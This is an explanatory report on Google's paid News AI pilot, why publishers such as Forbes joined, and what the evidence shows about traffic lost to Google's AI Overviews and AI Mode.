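# Why Forbes and other publishers are joining Google's paid News AI pilot

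## What is Google's News AI pilot?

The News AI pilot is a programme in which Google pays news publishers to supply content for testing AI features in Google News, its website and app for reading stories from many outlets. Google announced it in December 2025 with nine named partners. By October 2026 it covered more than 400 publications, including Forbes. Google built its search engine on articles it could crawl for free, and began paying for news content fairly recently.

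### The exchange of articles for visits

For about 20 years, publishers let Google use their articles in exchange for visitors. Google's crawler, a program that fetches web pages, copies articles into an index, and search results show a headline, a short extract and a link to the publisher's site. Google doesn't pay the publisher, which earns money when visitors see advertisements or subscribe. According to Media Operator's *Where are Google’s AI licensing deals?*, Google at first offered publishers the same terms for its AI products.

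Referral traffic means visits that reach a site through a link on another service, and Google has long sent a great deal of it. While developing an earlier paid product for news publishers, Google said that Google News and Search sent 24 billion visits a month.

Google and news publishers were arguing over payment well before AI was involved. *Why Google’s $1 billion deal with news publishers isn’t the end of their war* (Meyer, 2020) describes most of a decade of conflict over whether Google should pay for the extracts it displayed in Google News. Google also had far more money than the publishers. *Google announces AI deals with publishers* (Ponsford, 2025) puts Google's UK online advertising income at £20 billion a year or more, around ten times the combined advertising income of all professional online publishers there.

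Google's AI features change what readers see before they reach a link. Gemini is the name of both Google's chatbot and the family of AI models that write its search answers. An AI Overview is an AI-written answer above the links on a results page. AI Mode is a conversational version of search that replies with AI-written text and some links. Discover is the main news feed in Google's phone app, and it shows stories without a search. In July 2025 Google began adding AI summaries to Discover, starting in the US with topics such as sport and entertainment. MediaPost reported in *Google Seeks News Publishers For AI Initiative* that these summaries show several publishers' logos and a text that cites them, in place of one publication's headline.

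Google's AI answers still depend on fresh articles, because a language model is trained on a fixed body of text that includes nothing published later. To answer a question about yesterday's vote, Google's system fetches current pages from its index and bases the answer on them, a process known as grounding. PPC Land's *Google's new AI search guide challenges everything SEOs thought they knew* explained in May 2026 that without pages Google can crawl and index, the AI has nothing to ground its answers in. In a policy paper that Press Gazette covered in June 2026, Google acknowledged that some websites' content makes AI answers fresher and more factual. Publishers still supply that content, but they are less certain to get visits in return, because a reader who finds the answer on Google's page may have no reason to click.

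### From 20 outlets to 400 publications

A Media Operator, citing Bloomberg, reported that Google had at first told publishers privately that it had no interest in negotiating licences for their content. By then, OpenAI had signed agreements with several major publishers. Google's notable exception was a deal with the discussion site Reddit, reportedly worth $60 million.

In January 2025 Google announced a deal with The Associated Press, a news agency, for the Gemini app. On 22 July 2025 Bloomberg Law's *Google in Licensing Talks With News Groups, Following AI Rivals* (2025) first reported a pilot project, which Google planned to start with about 20 national news outlets. That number came from one unnamed person at an outlet Google had approached. A Google spokesperson said only that the company was experimenting with new types of partnerships.

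The launch followed on 10 December 2025. Stein and Zaidi (2025), in *Supporting the web with new features and partnerships*, announced it for Google, where Robby Stein runs product for Search and Jaffer Zaidi runs global news partnerships. They named nine partners:

- Der Spiegel (Germany)
- El País (Spain)
- Folha de S. Paulo (Brazil)
- Infobae (Argentina)
- Kompas (Indonesia)
- The Guardian (UK)
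- The Times of India
- The Washington Examiner and The Washington Post (US)

The list ended with "among others", so at least nine titles are in the pilot. The named titles are large and mostly national, which fits the Bloomberg report. Google said the pilot aims to explore how AI can help "drive more engaged audiences".

In the same announcement, Google described several free product changes that are easy to confuse with the pilot. Preferred Sources lets readers choose outlets they want to see more often among the top stories in Search. Google was also adding links to AI Mode and highlighting links from a reader's own news subscriptions. Publishers don't have to sign a contract for these changes, and they aren't paid for them.

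The Financial Times joined in February 2026. Its chief executive, Jon Slade, announced the agreement at a London conference on 11 February, describing a deal "licensing FT journalism into a series of AI pilot projects" (Tobitt, 2026, *Google promises ‘more focused deals’ with news publishers*). He said the deal had taken a long time to reach and added, "We don't yet know precisely where this will take us."

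At the same event, Sulina Connal, who leads Google's news and books partnerships in Europe, promised "more focused deals" that would improve what users get, along with "a slightly more scaled approach". She said Google was testing different kinds of deals and meant to continue. The growth that followed looks more like the scaled approach than the focused deals.

In June 2026 the technology news outlet The Information reported that Google had been pitching the pilot to publishers, offering promotion in Google News and the Gemini chatbot. The outlet called the promotion valuable at a time when publishers were complaining that traffic from traditional search had dropped by as much as half.

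On 15 October 2026 Google announced the new total under the headline *400 publications are now partnering with us on our News AI pilot program*. *Google ニュース「News AI pilot program」世界400以上のメディアに拡大* (石井, 2026), published on the Japanese technology site Jetstream, gives the fullest account of the membership. The additions it lists are the internationally known Axios, CNN, the Financial Times and Forbes, and the American local or regional publishers The Post and Courier, The Texas Tribune, Oil City News and Shaw Media. Google does not yet run the pilot in Japan. The Financial Times had signed eight months earlier, so the October list evidently includes everyone who had joined since the launch and gives little indication of how many joined that autumn.

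The figure of 400 counts what Google calls "publications", and one company can own dozens of them. A single contract with a newspaper group such as Shaw Media could add many papers to the total, so the number of companies that have signed is probably well below 400.

CNN was the largest television name in the announcement. CNN (2026) described a multi-year partnership that gives Google "enhanced content rights", meaning permission to use its content in ways that ordinary search indexing does not cover. *CNN signs AI partnership with Google to license its content* (Sicurella, 2026), in the *Atlanta Journal-Constitution*, reported that CNN receives compensation for these rights and that Google may use more of its journalism and intellectual property. A Reuters story published by BNN Bloomberg, *CNN, Axios and other publishers join Google’s AI news program* (2026), reported that this was CNN's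 first partnership since Paramount Skydance completed its purchase of CNN's parent, Warner Bros Discovery. Paramount's chief executive, David Ellison, wants the combined group to be a technology-driven media business. CNN also told Reuters that it has several other commercial partnerships and is talking to more companies, so its deal with Google does not appear to be exclusive.

### The two features under test

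Google is testing article overviews and audio briefings. It named both features at the launch and was still testing them in October 2026.

An article overview is an AI-written preview of one article that appears only on a participating publication's page in Google News. Each outlet's page collects its recent stories, and Google has generated these pages automatically since March 2025, according to PPC Land's *Google tests AI article summaries for select publishers amid traffic concerns*. The search consultant Glenn Gabe found the first live example on The Washington Post's page on 11 December 2025, a day after the launch. According to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google News AI-Powered Article Overviews Go Live For Some Publishers* (2025), which relayed his findings, Google labelled the feature "Story previews", put a notice at the top that AI was involved, and included a prominent link to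 the article.

Readers come to article overviews and AI Overviews in different ways, despite the similar names. Somebody who gets an AI Overview has typed a question into Search and may have no particular newspaper in mind. The answer can draw on several sites, which compete for whatever clicks remain. An article overview appears once a reader has already gone to a particular publication's page, such as The Washington Post's. It covers a single Post article, credits only the Post, and links to the Post's own site, where the paper can show advertising or ask for a subscription. This format is much better for publishers, but its reach is much smaller because only people who browse Google News by publication see it. The pilot does not replace AI Overviews or change how they treat the same publisher's articles in Search.

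Audio briefings read out AI summaries of the news for people who would rather listen, and listeners can customise what they contain, according to 石井. Google has disclosed less about this feature. Stein and Zaidi promised clear attribution and links to articles for both the briefings and the written previews, and Google repeated the promise in October. How this works is clear for a written preview but less so for audio. Someone listening in the car can hear a newspaper's name but can't tap a link, and Stein and Zaidi did not explain how the briefing would get a listener to the article.

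According to The Information, the pilot also promotes publishers in the Gemini chatbot, whereas at the launch Google's Stein and Zaidi placed article overviews only on Google News pages. Either Google expanded the plan between December and June, or it offered publishers more than it had announced.

### What Google says it pays for

Google's description of what it pays for changed over the pilot's first ten months. In December 2025, Stein and Zaidi wrote that Google pays its commercial partners "for extended display rights and content delivery methods like APIs". Display rights let Google show more of an article than a headline and a short extract. An API is a direct connection between computer systems that lets a publisher send Google articles in a structured format, so Google doesn't have to collect them from the website. Stein and Zaidi were describing all of Google's partnerships, more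 than 3,000 in over 50 countries, and mentioned the pilot only in the next paragraph. Journalists applied the phrase to the pilot anyway, which was reasonable because Google had offered no other description.

Ponsford noted that Google did not mention licensing in its announcement, whereas OpenAI and Microsoft did when they signed publishers. The distinction matters to publishers because a company can pay to display articles without conceding that it owes money when its AI uses them.

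By October 2026, Google now explicitly tied the payments to AI development. MediaPost's *Google Pays News Publishers For Content, Expands AI Pilot* (2026) called the pilot a licensing programme and reported that Google was paying for the delivery and use of content to develop new AI features. Reuters likewise described an exchange of money for enhanced content rights that let Google develop new AI features. This is still some way from paying each time an article helps produce an answer in Search. The announcements also leave the scope of "use" to the contracts, and Google did not disclose the financial terms.

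### News Showcase and Google's other arrangements

Google ran an earlier programme of this kind, Google News Showcase, which it launched on 1 October 2020 with a budget of $1 billion. In *Some first numbers on how News Showcase is working*, Google described it as a programme that pays publishers to curate content in Google News and Discover. Showcase editors choose the stories and how to present them, whereas in the pilot Google's AI writes the text readers see. Within months of the Showcase launch, Google had signed close to 600 publishers in more than a dozen countries, over 90% of them local, regional or community newspapers. By comparison, the pilot's 400 publications after ten months is a respectable but unexceptional number.

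Showcase nominally paid publishers for their presence on Google News. Ponsford reported that Google had distributed at least $1 billion through it, and that many in the industry saw it as a goodwill or lobbying measure. In *Google's AI deals repeat Showcase playbook* (2025), David Buttle, who has worked for years on publishers' dealings with technology platforms, called Showcase a hidden product of no real use to readers. He argued that Google benefited from the contract terms, which secured its access to content for the products that mattered to it and helped it head off regulators and lawsuits.

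Buttle expected the pilot to follow the same pattern, with Google building deals around a marginal product, signing the largest publishers first to set the market's norms, and then expanding only as far as it needed content. Small publishers would likely be left out. He was writing five days after the launch and the contracts were secret, so he was inferring this from Google's past conduct. So far, the order of events has matched his prediction, as big national titles joined first and a broad intake followed. The inclusion of Oil City News, a local site in Wyoming, fits less well with his expectation about small publishers, although most of the world's small newsrooms are still not among the 400 titles.

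The older payments may not continue alongside the new ones. In June 2026, PYMNTS's *Google Tells News Publishers to Share Content for AI Training* cited a report by The Information, based on an unnamed source, that Google planned to end the annual fee it pays publishers to feature their articles in Google News. That description matches Showcase. Publishers that stayed out of the pilot would eventually lose the income. If the report is right, some of the 400 joined to keep money they already had, so the pilot's growth is weaker evidence of enthusiasm than it looks.

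Google also buys real-time news for the Gemini app under deals separate from the pilot. The Associated Press, Yonhap in South Korea, Antara in Indonesia and Estadão in Brazil each supply a feed. Three of the four are news agencies, which ordinarily sell reports for others to publish. Google's *Working with The Associated Press to provide fresh results* quoted the agency's chief revenue officer, Kristin Heitmann, who welcomed Google's recognition of AP's journalism "in the development of its generative AI products". Gemini uses the feeds to answer users' questions with current information. An article overview, by contrast, introduces a story that the reader can open on the publisher's site.

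The AI contribution pilot is another separate test, despite the similar name. It is open to many kinds of website besides news and pays monthly when Google judges that a site's content contributed significantly to AI answers, as Davies and Guaglione reported in *Google rolls out pay-per-value AI licensing program to publishers* (2026). Participants see the amount in Search Console, Google's free dashboard for site owners.

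## What did Forbes say about joining, and what did it not say?

Nina Gould, Forbes's chief innovation officer, said that Google pays Forbes to take part in the News AI pilot and that Forbes expects to gain insights from the arrangement. She was speaking on 13 October 2026 in London, at a conference for media executives run by the trade publication Digiday. She declined to give the terms.

Google pays the pilot's other members too, so Gould's remark about payment tells us little about how Forbes's deal compares with theirs.

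Her remark about insights suggests that Forbes wants information as well as money. It's fairly weak evidence of how much Forbes values that information, because an executive who won't discuss the price has good reason to talk about other benefits. "Insights" could mean data that Google agreed to provide under the contract, or simply what Forbes expects its staff to learn by taking part.

### Who was speaking for Forbes

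Gould started out as a designer and coder at Forbes.com, according to OpenWeb's podcast episode *Evolving a 108-Year-Old Brand with Nina Gould* (2025). Forbes promoted her from chief product officer to chief innovation officer in July 2025. *Forbes shuffles leadership, aiming for more growth* (Roush, 2025) reported that she took charge of technology, product and design, data and business intelligence, and audience growth. She also runs some businesses that earn revenue directly, including eCommerce.

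Forbes created an AI & Strategic Platforms Group in the same reshuffle to find and build its next sources of revenue. Kyle Vinansky, previously senior vice president of global sales, leads the group as chief business and strategy officer. He also oversees a task force meant to build the Forbes brand on each platform, keep the audience growing and find ways to make money there. A paid agreement with Google closely fits these aims, so Vinansky's group may well have handled the deal.

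If so, Gould's emphasis on insights may partly reflect her job. Her departments would use whatever Forbes learns, for example to change how it presents articles or decide which readers to pursue. Vinansky, whose group is responsible for finding revenue, might have put the payment first.

### What Forbes has at stake

The reshuffle also shows, in outline, how Forbes makes money. Besides eCommerce, Gould oversees "brand solutions" and "accolades", the business built on Forbes's rankings and awards. Another executive, Leann Bonanno, runs sales, marketing and the ForbesLive events.

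A fall in visits from Google would not hurt all of these equally. Web advertising needs people to open the pages, and a publisher's eCommerce business generally needs readers who arrive ready to buy. Events and accolades depend less directly on daily clicks, although they need people to know and respect the Forbes name.

Gould was discussing the loss of Google traffic more than a year before the London event. In September 2025, she and OpenWeb discussed "Google Zero", the industry's nickname for the point at which Google stops sending visitors to publishers. They also discussed the need to reinvent advertising for a "post-scale era", in which publishers would sell the attention of engaged readers instead of relying on audience size.

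Digiday billed the London session as "The Post-Traffic Publisher: What Are We Actually Building For?", moderated by its senior media editor, Jessica Davies. According to the description, AI answer engines, software agents and data partners now use publishers' articles alongside human readers, and some of that use never produces a page view. The session was about what should replace the page view as the basic unit of the business. Possible answers included licensing, citations in AI answers, direct relationships with readers, and commerce. This was the organisers' framing, so it shows what they wanted Gould to discuss and isn't a statement of Forbes's strategy.

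Two other members of the pilot, the Financial Times and CNN, had executives on the programme that day, and their sessions were also about earning money with less help from search. The Financial Times session was on protecting and expanding its subscriber base. CNN's international commercial arm was there to explain how it earns new revenue from its publishing products, which Digiday linked to a wider move away from "overreliance on search and social". Taking Google's money is reasonably consistent with these publishers' efforts to depend less on its traffic, particularly if Google pays a fixed fee, which would not shrink when readers stopped clicking.

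### What Forbes has not disclosed

It is unknown whether Forbes receives a fixed fee or how much it is paid. Gould refused to give terms, but Google has also kept the pilot's financial terms private, so the refusal doesn't suggest that the sum is especially large or small.

Forbes has not given the length of its agreement either. CNN described its own as a multi-year partnership, but Google may not have offered every publisher the same term. A short contract would let Forbes leave or ask for more money once it saw how readers responded to the AI features. A longer one would give it steadier income but less room to renegotiate if those features became important to Google.

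It is also unknown what rights Forbes granted. Letting Google show an AI-written preview on Forbes's own Google News page would be a modest concession, while letting it use the whole Forbes archive to develop other AI products would be a much bigger one. A publisher could describe either as taking part in the pilot.

The evidence on exclusivity is better, although it comes from other members. CNN is still talking to more companies, and *Who's suing AI and who's signing* (Tobitt, 2026) reported in June that Brazil's Folha de S. Paulo had settled its lawsuit against OpenAI with a commercial deal. Google's contracts evidently leave at least some publishers free to sell to its competitors. Forbes probably has similar freedom, but its contract could differ.

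Forbes also has not said what data, if any, it will receive. It can already see its search performance in Search Console, so the insights Gould mentioned would be much more useful if Google also showed Forbes how people use the AI features, such as how often they open an article after reading its preview.

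## How much Google traffic are publishers losing to AI answers?

In the best experiment so far, people clicked through to websites about 40% less often when Google showed an AI Overview. That figure doesn't apply to all of a publisher's Google visits, because most searches in the experiment produced no AI Overview, and some readers arrive through Discover or Google News. Publishers' own counts of visits from Google search show falls of 7% to 37%, depending on who counted and when. AI answers probably explain only part of the larger falls.

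Much of the public argument confuses click rate, total visits from search, and total visits from Google. The click rate is the share of searches in which somebody clicks through to a website, and most studies of AI Overviews measure something close to this. Total visits from search also depend on how many searches people make, and total visits from Google also include those from Discover and Google News.

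### How an AI answer removes a visit

Publishers can lose a visit when an AI Overview answers the question before the reader reaches a link. *Charity websites hit by rollout of Google AI answers* (McPhee, 2026) describes a search for "what to do when I get blood cancer". Google responded with a 270-word summary that took much of its information from the charity Blood Cancer UK, whose main link was far down the page.

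The charity told McPhee that views of its leukaemia page had fallen 53% and views of its lymphoma page 28%, while views of its general information hub had held fairly steady. Its associate director, Kate Keightley, concluded that the losses came from narrow factual searches, not a wider loss of interest. That is reasonable, but one charity's figures can't rule out other causes. News publishers have the same problem with articles that answer a simple question, such as when a tax deadline falls.

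AI Mode also keeps readers on Google for follow-up questions. A reader who learns that interest rates have gone up can ask in the same conversation what this means for a mortgage. In ordinary search, that question might have led to a newspaper's explainer.

AI summaries can also cost publishers visits in Discover, where readers don't type a question. The summaries, each about two sentences long, had reached the UK by June 2026, Tobitt (2026) reported in *Google AI changes could deal further blow to publisher Discover traffic*. Nicola Agius, who runs search and Discover strategy at the British newspaper group Reach, found one that grouped 14 publishers' stories about Jennifer Lopez appearing at an Ariana Grande concert. She could click through only to the main publisher, People. The outlets had taken several angles, and she said she would happily have opened more than one story. Google was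 showing these summaries only sporadically at the time, so they probably explain little of the decline up to then.

### Clicks when an AI Overview appears

The Pew Research Center, a non-profit research organisation in Washington, first published its comparison of searches with and without AI Overviews in July 2025. Its researchers gave a fuller account a year later in *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues, 2026). The study used March 2025 browsing records from 900 US adults who had agreed to install tracking software. They made 68,879 distinct Google searches, about 18% of which produced an AI Overview.

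People clicked on a search result in 8% of visits to pages with an AI Overview, compared with 15% of visits to pages without one. They clicked on a source cited in the AI Overview in only 1% of visits. They stopped browsing after 26% of visits to pages with an AI Overview, compared with 16% of visits to pages without one.

AI Overviews tend to appear for longer searches and questions, which might get fewer clicks anyway. Chapekis and colleagues used a regression to adjust for the wording of each search and each person's habits, and the gap in clicks remained. The regression can't adjust for everything, such as whether somebody only wanted a quick fact, and the researchers don't claim that AI Overviews caused the gap. They also collected the results pages on 10 and 11 April, after the searches were made, so they will have misjudged whether some of the original pages had an AI Overview. Random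 errors of that kind would normally make the gap look smaller than it was. The Pew Research Center (2025) also notes that its browsing data covers only web browsers, which leaves out searches in phone apps.

A randomised experiment deals with the question of cause much better. For *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic* (2026), Agarwal and Sen recruited 1,065 Americans who used Google in the Chrome browser on a desktop computer. Saharsh Agarwal works at the Indian School of Business, which funded the study, and Ananya Sen at Carnegie Mellon University. The participants installed a browser extension in January 2026 and kept it for two weeks. It assigned them at random to one of three groups:

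- 396 people saw Google's ordinary results.
- 374 people saw the same results without AI Overviews. The extension deleted each one and moved the links up to fill the space.
- 295 people went to AI Mode for every search.

When a search triggered an AI Overview, people who could see it made 0.38 clicks to outside websites per search, compared with 0.61 for people whose extension hid it. With the overview visible, 72% of these searches led to no outside click, compared with 54% when it was hidden. Agarwal and Sen revised the paper in June 2026, and according to PPC Land, the reduction in clicks in the new version is 39.8%.

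Several checks support the result. The first two groups behaved almost identically on searches that triggered no AI Overview, so the extension doesn't seem to have changed how people clicked. Over 95% of people in both groups noticed no change to their search page or weren't sure. People who saw AI Overviews made no more searches than people who didn't, so extra searches didn't make up for the lost clicks.

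Almost all of the effect came from AI Overviews at the top of the page, where Google put more than 80% of them. When an AI Overview appeared there, the first ordinary link got 0.12 clicks per search, compared with 0.23 when the extension hid the overview. AI Overviews lower down made no difference. Agarwal and Sen caution that Google chooses the placement, so searches with an overview at the top may differ in other ways from those with one lower down. Still, publishers whose links rank first appear to stand to lose the most clicks.

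The AI Mode results are less reliable because many people in that group removed the extension or installed another one to get around it. Those who stayed clicked through to outside sites 0.36 times per search, compared with 0.53 in the ordinary group, according to PPC Land.

In August 2026, Stephanie Wang and four colleagues posted the results of a second randomised experiment, with 1,100 participants. They had registered the design in advance, which makes it harder to select favourable results afterwards. Lazuk's *Examining New Research* (2026) reports that removing AI Overviews and AI Mode raised the share of searches that led to an outside click by 8.8 percentage points. Giving people only AI Mode cut that share by 18.8 points, and news sites were among those that lost clicks. People in AI Mode spent longer on each search session, but they trusted the information less and were 11.2 points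 more likely to use a rival search engine.

The two experiments had very similar results. In Agarwal and Sen's data, hiding the AI Overview raised the share of searches with a click by 18 percentage points among the 42% of searches that triggered one, or by nearly 8 points averaged over all searches.

Some larger estimates cover only one position on the results page. *New Research* (2026), a Business Wire press release based on 300,000 search terms, put the drop in the top-ranked link's click rate at 58% between December 2023 and December 2025. A publisher whose pages also rank lower, or appear for searches without an AI Overview, would not see its traffic fall by 58%.

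Some evidence also suggests that the effect has eased. Semrush, which sells search marketing software, found that the share of searches with AI Overviews that ended without a click fell from more than 45% in January 2025 to 38% in October, according to AdExchanger. People may be getting used to AI Overviews and clicking more, or Google may have started showing them for different kinds of searches.

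### Total visits from search

Agarwal and Sen's figures suggest that AI Overviews reduce total clicks from search by roughly 15%. People made about 0.63 clicks to outside websites on each search without an AI Overview. Combining this with the 42% of searches that triggered one gives an average across all searches of about 0.62 clicks without AI Overviews and 0.53 with them. The estimate covers American desktop users and websites of every kind, so the loss for news publishers could be quite different. The loss would grow if Google showed AI Overviews on more searches.

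Wikipedia publishes counts of how many people reach each article from search engines, so researchers can measure actual visits. *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan, University of Washington, 2026) compares about 500,000 English articles with their German versions, and a similar number with their French versions, from December 2023 to December 2024. The comparison works because Google made AI Overviews standard in the US in May 2024 but did not do so in Germany or France that year.

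After the launch, search visits to the English articles fell by 5.45% relative to the German ones and 4.82% relative to the French ones, or about 100 million visits a month. The percentage is low partly because only about 40% of English Wikipedia's traffic comes from the US, and Google showed AI Overviews on only some searches there. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan suggest that other publishers may suffer more than Wikipedia. Google disputes how the study measures referrals, as Southern (2026) reported in *What Wikipedia Reveals About AI Overviews And Web Traffic*.

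Publishers' own figures show larger falls, but these include every cause of decline. Digital Content Next, an American trade association whose members include The New York Times, Condé Nast and Vox, collected figures from 19 members for eight weeks in May and June 2025, Digiday reported. Twelve of the 19 were news companies. Kint (2025) wrote in *Facts* that the median member's visits from Google search were down 10% on a year earlier. News brands were down 7% and the others 14%. The association campaigns against Google on this issue and has an obvious interest in showing a large loss, yet its figures are among the lowest.

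The falls measured since then are much steeper. Axios' *Small publishers hit hardest by search traffic declines* (2026) published data from Chartbeat, whose audience-tracking software is used on thousands of publishers' sites worldwide. The data show page views from Google search falling 34% between December 2024 and December 2025. In November 2026, Southern's *Ziff Davis Says Organic Google Referrals Fell About 37%* (2026) reported a fall of about 37% at one large American digital publisher.

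A 34% fall is more than twice the 15% that the experiment implies. The comparison is rough because the two figures cover different people and sites. But it suggests that AI Overviews are a substantial cause of the decline, though not the only one.

### Will UK publishers' search traffic halve by 2027?

The Association of Online Publishers, a British trade body, projects that Google search traffic to leading UK publishers will halve by the third quarter of 2027 (Reeves, 2026, *Google search traffic to leading UK publishers set to halve*). It paid the consultancy DJB Strategies to analyse six months of traffic at eight large publishing groups, covering 147 sites and 10.8 billion page views. Visits from Google search fell by 7.1% between the first and second quarters of 2025, and the projection extrapolates from that fall.

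It assumes that publishers lose another 7.1% of their remaining search traffic every quarter, or about a quarter of it every year. Ten quarters separate the start of 2025 from the third quarter of 2027, and 0.929 multiplied by itself ten times is 0.48. The arithmetic is therefore right, but the association observed only one of those ten falls. The result changes a great deal with the rate chosen:

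| Rate of decline, if it continued | Reported by | Per quarter | Per year | Traffic left after ten quarters | Time to halve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digital Content Next members | Kint | 2.6% | 10% | 77% | 6.6 years |
| UK study, news publishers | Reeves | 5% | 19% | 60% | 3.4 years |
| UK study, all publishers | Reeves | 7.1% | 26% | 48% | 2.4 years |
| Chartbeat's client sites | Axios | 9.9% | 34% | 35% | 1.7 years |
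| UK study, consumer and business-to-business publishers | Reeves | 18% | 55% | 14% | 0.9 years |

Comparing consecutive quarters can't separate a trend from seasonal changes. Google visits to sports content rose 37% from the first quarter to the second, and visits to travel content rose 22%. AI Overviews can't explain these increases. Visits to finance and business content fell 23%, but Britain's deadline for online tax returns is at the end of January, so people had more reason to look up financial questions in the first quarter. Comparing the second quarter with the same months of 2024 would have removed most of this problem.

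The study's data also ended a year before the association published the projection. By July 2026 the eight groups could check their own figures to see whether the decline had continued at 7.1%, but the projection does not use those figures.

Chartbeat's figures make the projection more believable, because search traffic across its network fell faster during 2025 than the projection assumes. However, Chartbeat's clients include many small publishers, which lost the most, while the UK study covered large, established groups. Some publishers could plausibly lose half their search traffic by late 2027, but the fall in a single quarter is weak evidence for that.

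In the study, Google visits fell by more than 20% for guides and how-to articles and by 4% for news reports, but rose by 4% for opinion pieces. Visits to how-to articles on finance and business, the subject Forbes is known for, fell by 52%. Seasonal changes may have affected that last figure, but AI answers better explain why guides in general did so much worse than opinion pieces, because Google can summarise instructions much more easily than it can replace a particular columnist. Reeves suggests that news publishers lost less than others because Google is more cautious about using AI Overviews for news.

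### Visits from all Google services

Search figures overstate the total loss for a publisher that gets many of its readers from Discover. According to Chartbeat, page views from Discover fell by 15% over the same year in which those from search fell by 34%. A publisher that started with equal traffic from each and had average losses in both would have lost about 25% of the total, and one that relied mostly on Discover would have lost less.

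AI may not have caused the fall in Discover traffic either. Tobitt reported that Google had already pushed publishers' stories down the feed in favour of posts from X and YouTube before it introduced AI summaries there in the UK. Losing traffic this way hurts publishers just as much, but a programme that improves AI features would not reverse it.

Chatbots have replaced very few of these visits. Axios reported that page views from ChatGPT more than tripled during 2025, but all chatbots together still supplied less than 1% of publishers' page views.

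### Google's reply

Google says its total clicks to websites are holding up. In August 2025, Liz Reid, its head of Search, wrote in *AI in Search is driving more queries and higher quality clicks* that organic clicks (clicks on unpaid links) had been "relatively stable" over the past year. In a passage quoted in Pixel Envy's *Google Says A.I. Search Is Just Great*, she added that Google was sending slightly more "quality clicks", which she defined as clicks after which the user doesn't quickly return to Google. She also said outside reports of dramatic declines relied on flawed methods, isolated examples and changes that happened before AI arrived in Search. Pixel Envy pointed out that Google didn't explain what "relatively stable" meant.

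In July 2026, Google executive Nick Fox wrote that AI features were sending websites billions of clicks a week, and Search as a whole billions a day. Search Engine Roundtable (2026) noted that Fox did not claim that clicks had increased. "Billions" is also too vague to show what share of clicks comes from AI features. In *Google Puts A Number On AI Search Clicks, Without The Data*, Southern (2026) observed that nobody outside Google can check either figure. Southern's *Google's Q2* (2026) contrasts these figures with the precise Search revenue that Google's parent company publishes every quarter.

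Reid's most recent argument, made in an interview reported in November 2026, is that "people don't want purely AI, they want AI and the web" (Schwartz, 2026, *Google Says Users Don't Just Want AI*). She also gave examples of websites that AI can easily replace and others that it can't. This comes closer than her 2025 statement to accepting that some sites will lose out.

Google has released very little data that would answer this question. Its Search Console reports on AI features leave out clicks, so publishers can see how often they appear in AI answers but not how many visits they get from them. *Google's AI Features Sent One Site An Estimated 21% Of Its Clicks* (Southern, 2026) describes a site that opted out of the AI features and estimated from the change in its traffic that they had supplied about 21% of its clicks from Google. One site proves little, but its estimate is a reason not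 to assume that AI answers send publishers no traffic.

Google's statement about total clicks could be true even if news publishers are losing a lot of traffic. The total covers every website, and clicks may have moved from news sites to others, such as shops and discussion forums. Growth in searches could also make up for a lower click rate. If AI Overviews cut clicks per search by 15%, Google would need about 18% more searches to keep total clicks the same. Google says people are searching more than ever. The experiment found that AI Overviews didn't cause people to search more, but searches may have grown for other reasons.

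Google's claim about the quality of clicks has less support. In their revised paper, Agarwal and Sen compared what people did after they clicked, with and without AI Overviews. If AI Overviews mainly removed worthless visits, the extra clicks in the group without them should have been worse. Southern (2026), in *Google AI Overviews Study Finds Lost Clicks Weren't Lower Quality*, reported no measurable difference in how long people stayed on the site, how often they left straight away, or how often they returned to search. The last two measures are close to Google's definition of quality. Agarwal and Sen also found that links inside AI Overviews supplied only about 8% of all clicks. The experiment lasted two weeks, while Google's claim compares one year with another, so both could be accurate, but Google hasn't published the data behind its claim. Competition authorities in several countries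 are now examining these effects, and Radsch (2026), in *No Cure Without Evidence?*, urges them to use the experiment.

### Other causes of the decline

*Strategic Response of News Publishers to Generative AI* (2025) describes a drop in visits to news sites after early 2023, more than a year before Google launched AI Overviews in May 2024. Visits from search fell again after the launch, but so did direct visits, in which readers go straight to a publisher's site. AI Overviews can't easily explain the drop in direct visits. Weaker demand for news is a more likely cause, and it would also reduce searches for news.

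Google also released a major update to its ranking system in August 2024, three months after launching AI Overviews in the US, so simply comparing one publisher's traffic before and after the launch would mix the two effects. The experiments avoid this problem because all their participants used Google during the same weeks.

Outlook Business' *Google Refutes Claims AI Search Is Killing Publisher Traffic* reported that people increasingly look up products on TikTok, Instagram, Amazon and Reddit. This could reduce Google traffic to publishers that earn commission from product reviews, since someone who watches a video review on TikTok may never search Google for a written one.

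Chatbots also take searches away from Google, and they send fewer people to websites. *AI Search as an Information Intermediary* (Shi, Gu and Zhu, 2026) tracked the desktop browsing of 45,386 American households between October 2024 and July 2025. Households briefly used ordinary search engines more after they started using ChatGPT, but by weeks 20 to 30 they were making about 39% fewer searches than before they started. Across a larger sample, 31.1% of Google searches led to a visit to another website, compared with 5.4% of ChatGPT sessions. The comparison isn't exact, because many people use ChatGPT for tasks like drafting a letter, which never involved a website.

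Chatbots probably explain only a small part of the losses up to mid-2025. At its peak in that period, ChatGPT reached about 8% of the households in a month, while Google's reach stayed near 49%. The traffic-measurement company Similarweb estimated that 95% of ChatGPT's users still use Google, according to Southern (2026) in *People Aren't Leaving Google For AI. They're Using Both*. The effect of chatbots has probably grown since mid-2025. OpenAI reported in November 2026 that ChatGPT was handling one-fifth as many searches as Google, according to Shi and colleagues.

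## What does Google pay, and what rights does it get?

Google has not said what it pays any publisher in the News AI pilot. It says the payments are for delivering articles and for "enhanced content rights", which could cover anything from a longer preview to training an AI model. Reporters have learned more about the separate AI contribution pilot, which pays several small and midsize websites less than 0.1% of their advertising revenue.

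### What Google buys in the News AI pilot

Delivery means sending articles to Google directly, for example through an API. A direct feed can carry corrections as soon as an editor makes them and, if the publisher agrees, include articles behind a paywall. The contract determines what Google may do with the articles.

Google's description of those rights broadened within about six months. In December 2025, it said it paid its partners for "extended display rights". In June 2026, Markham Erickson, Google's vice president for government affairs and public policy, wrote in *Google’s ongoing commitment to supporting the information ecosystem* that publishers in the pilot were paid for "enhanced content rights and specialized delivery methods". Given his role, he presumably chose the words carefully. Display rights cover what readers see, while content rights could also cover other uses, such as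 training AI models.

Google said in October that it was paying to use content to develop new AI features, MediaPost reported. That could mean training a model on the articles, or only running an existing model on them to check how good its summaries are.

On 25 June 2026, The Information reported that Google was asking publishers in the pilot for broad rights to use their content. According to PYMNTS, the story cited one unnamed source. PYMNTS's own headline presented the choice as sharing content for AI training or losing fees, and MediaPost's *Google Looks To Reportedly Broaden Publisher Licensing Deals* (2026) also said the broader permissions would let Google train its models. Both outlets appear to have followed The Information's story, so they add little independent support for the claim about training.

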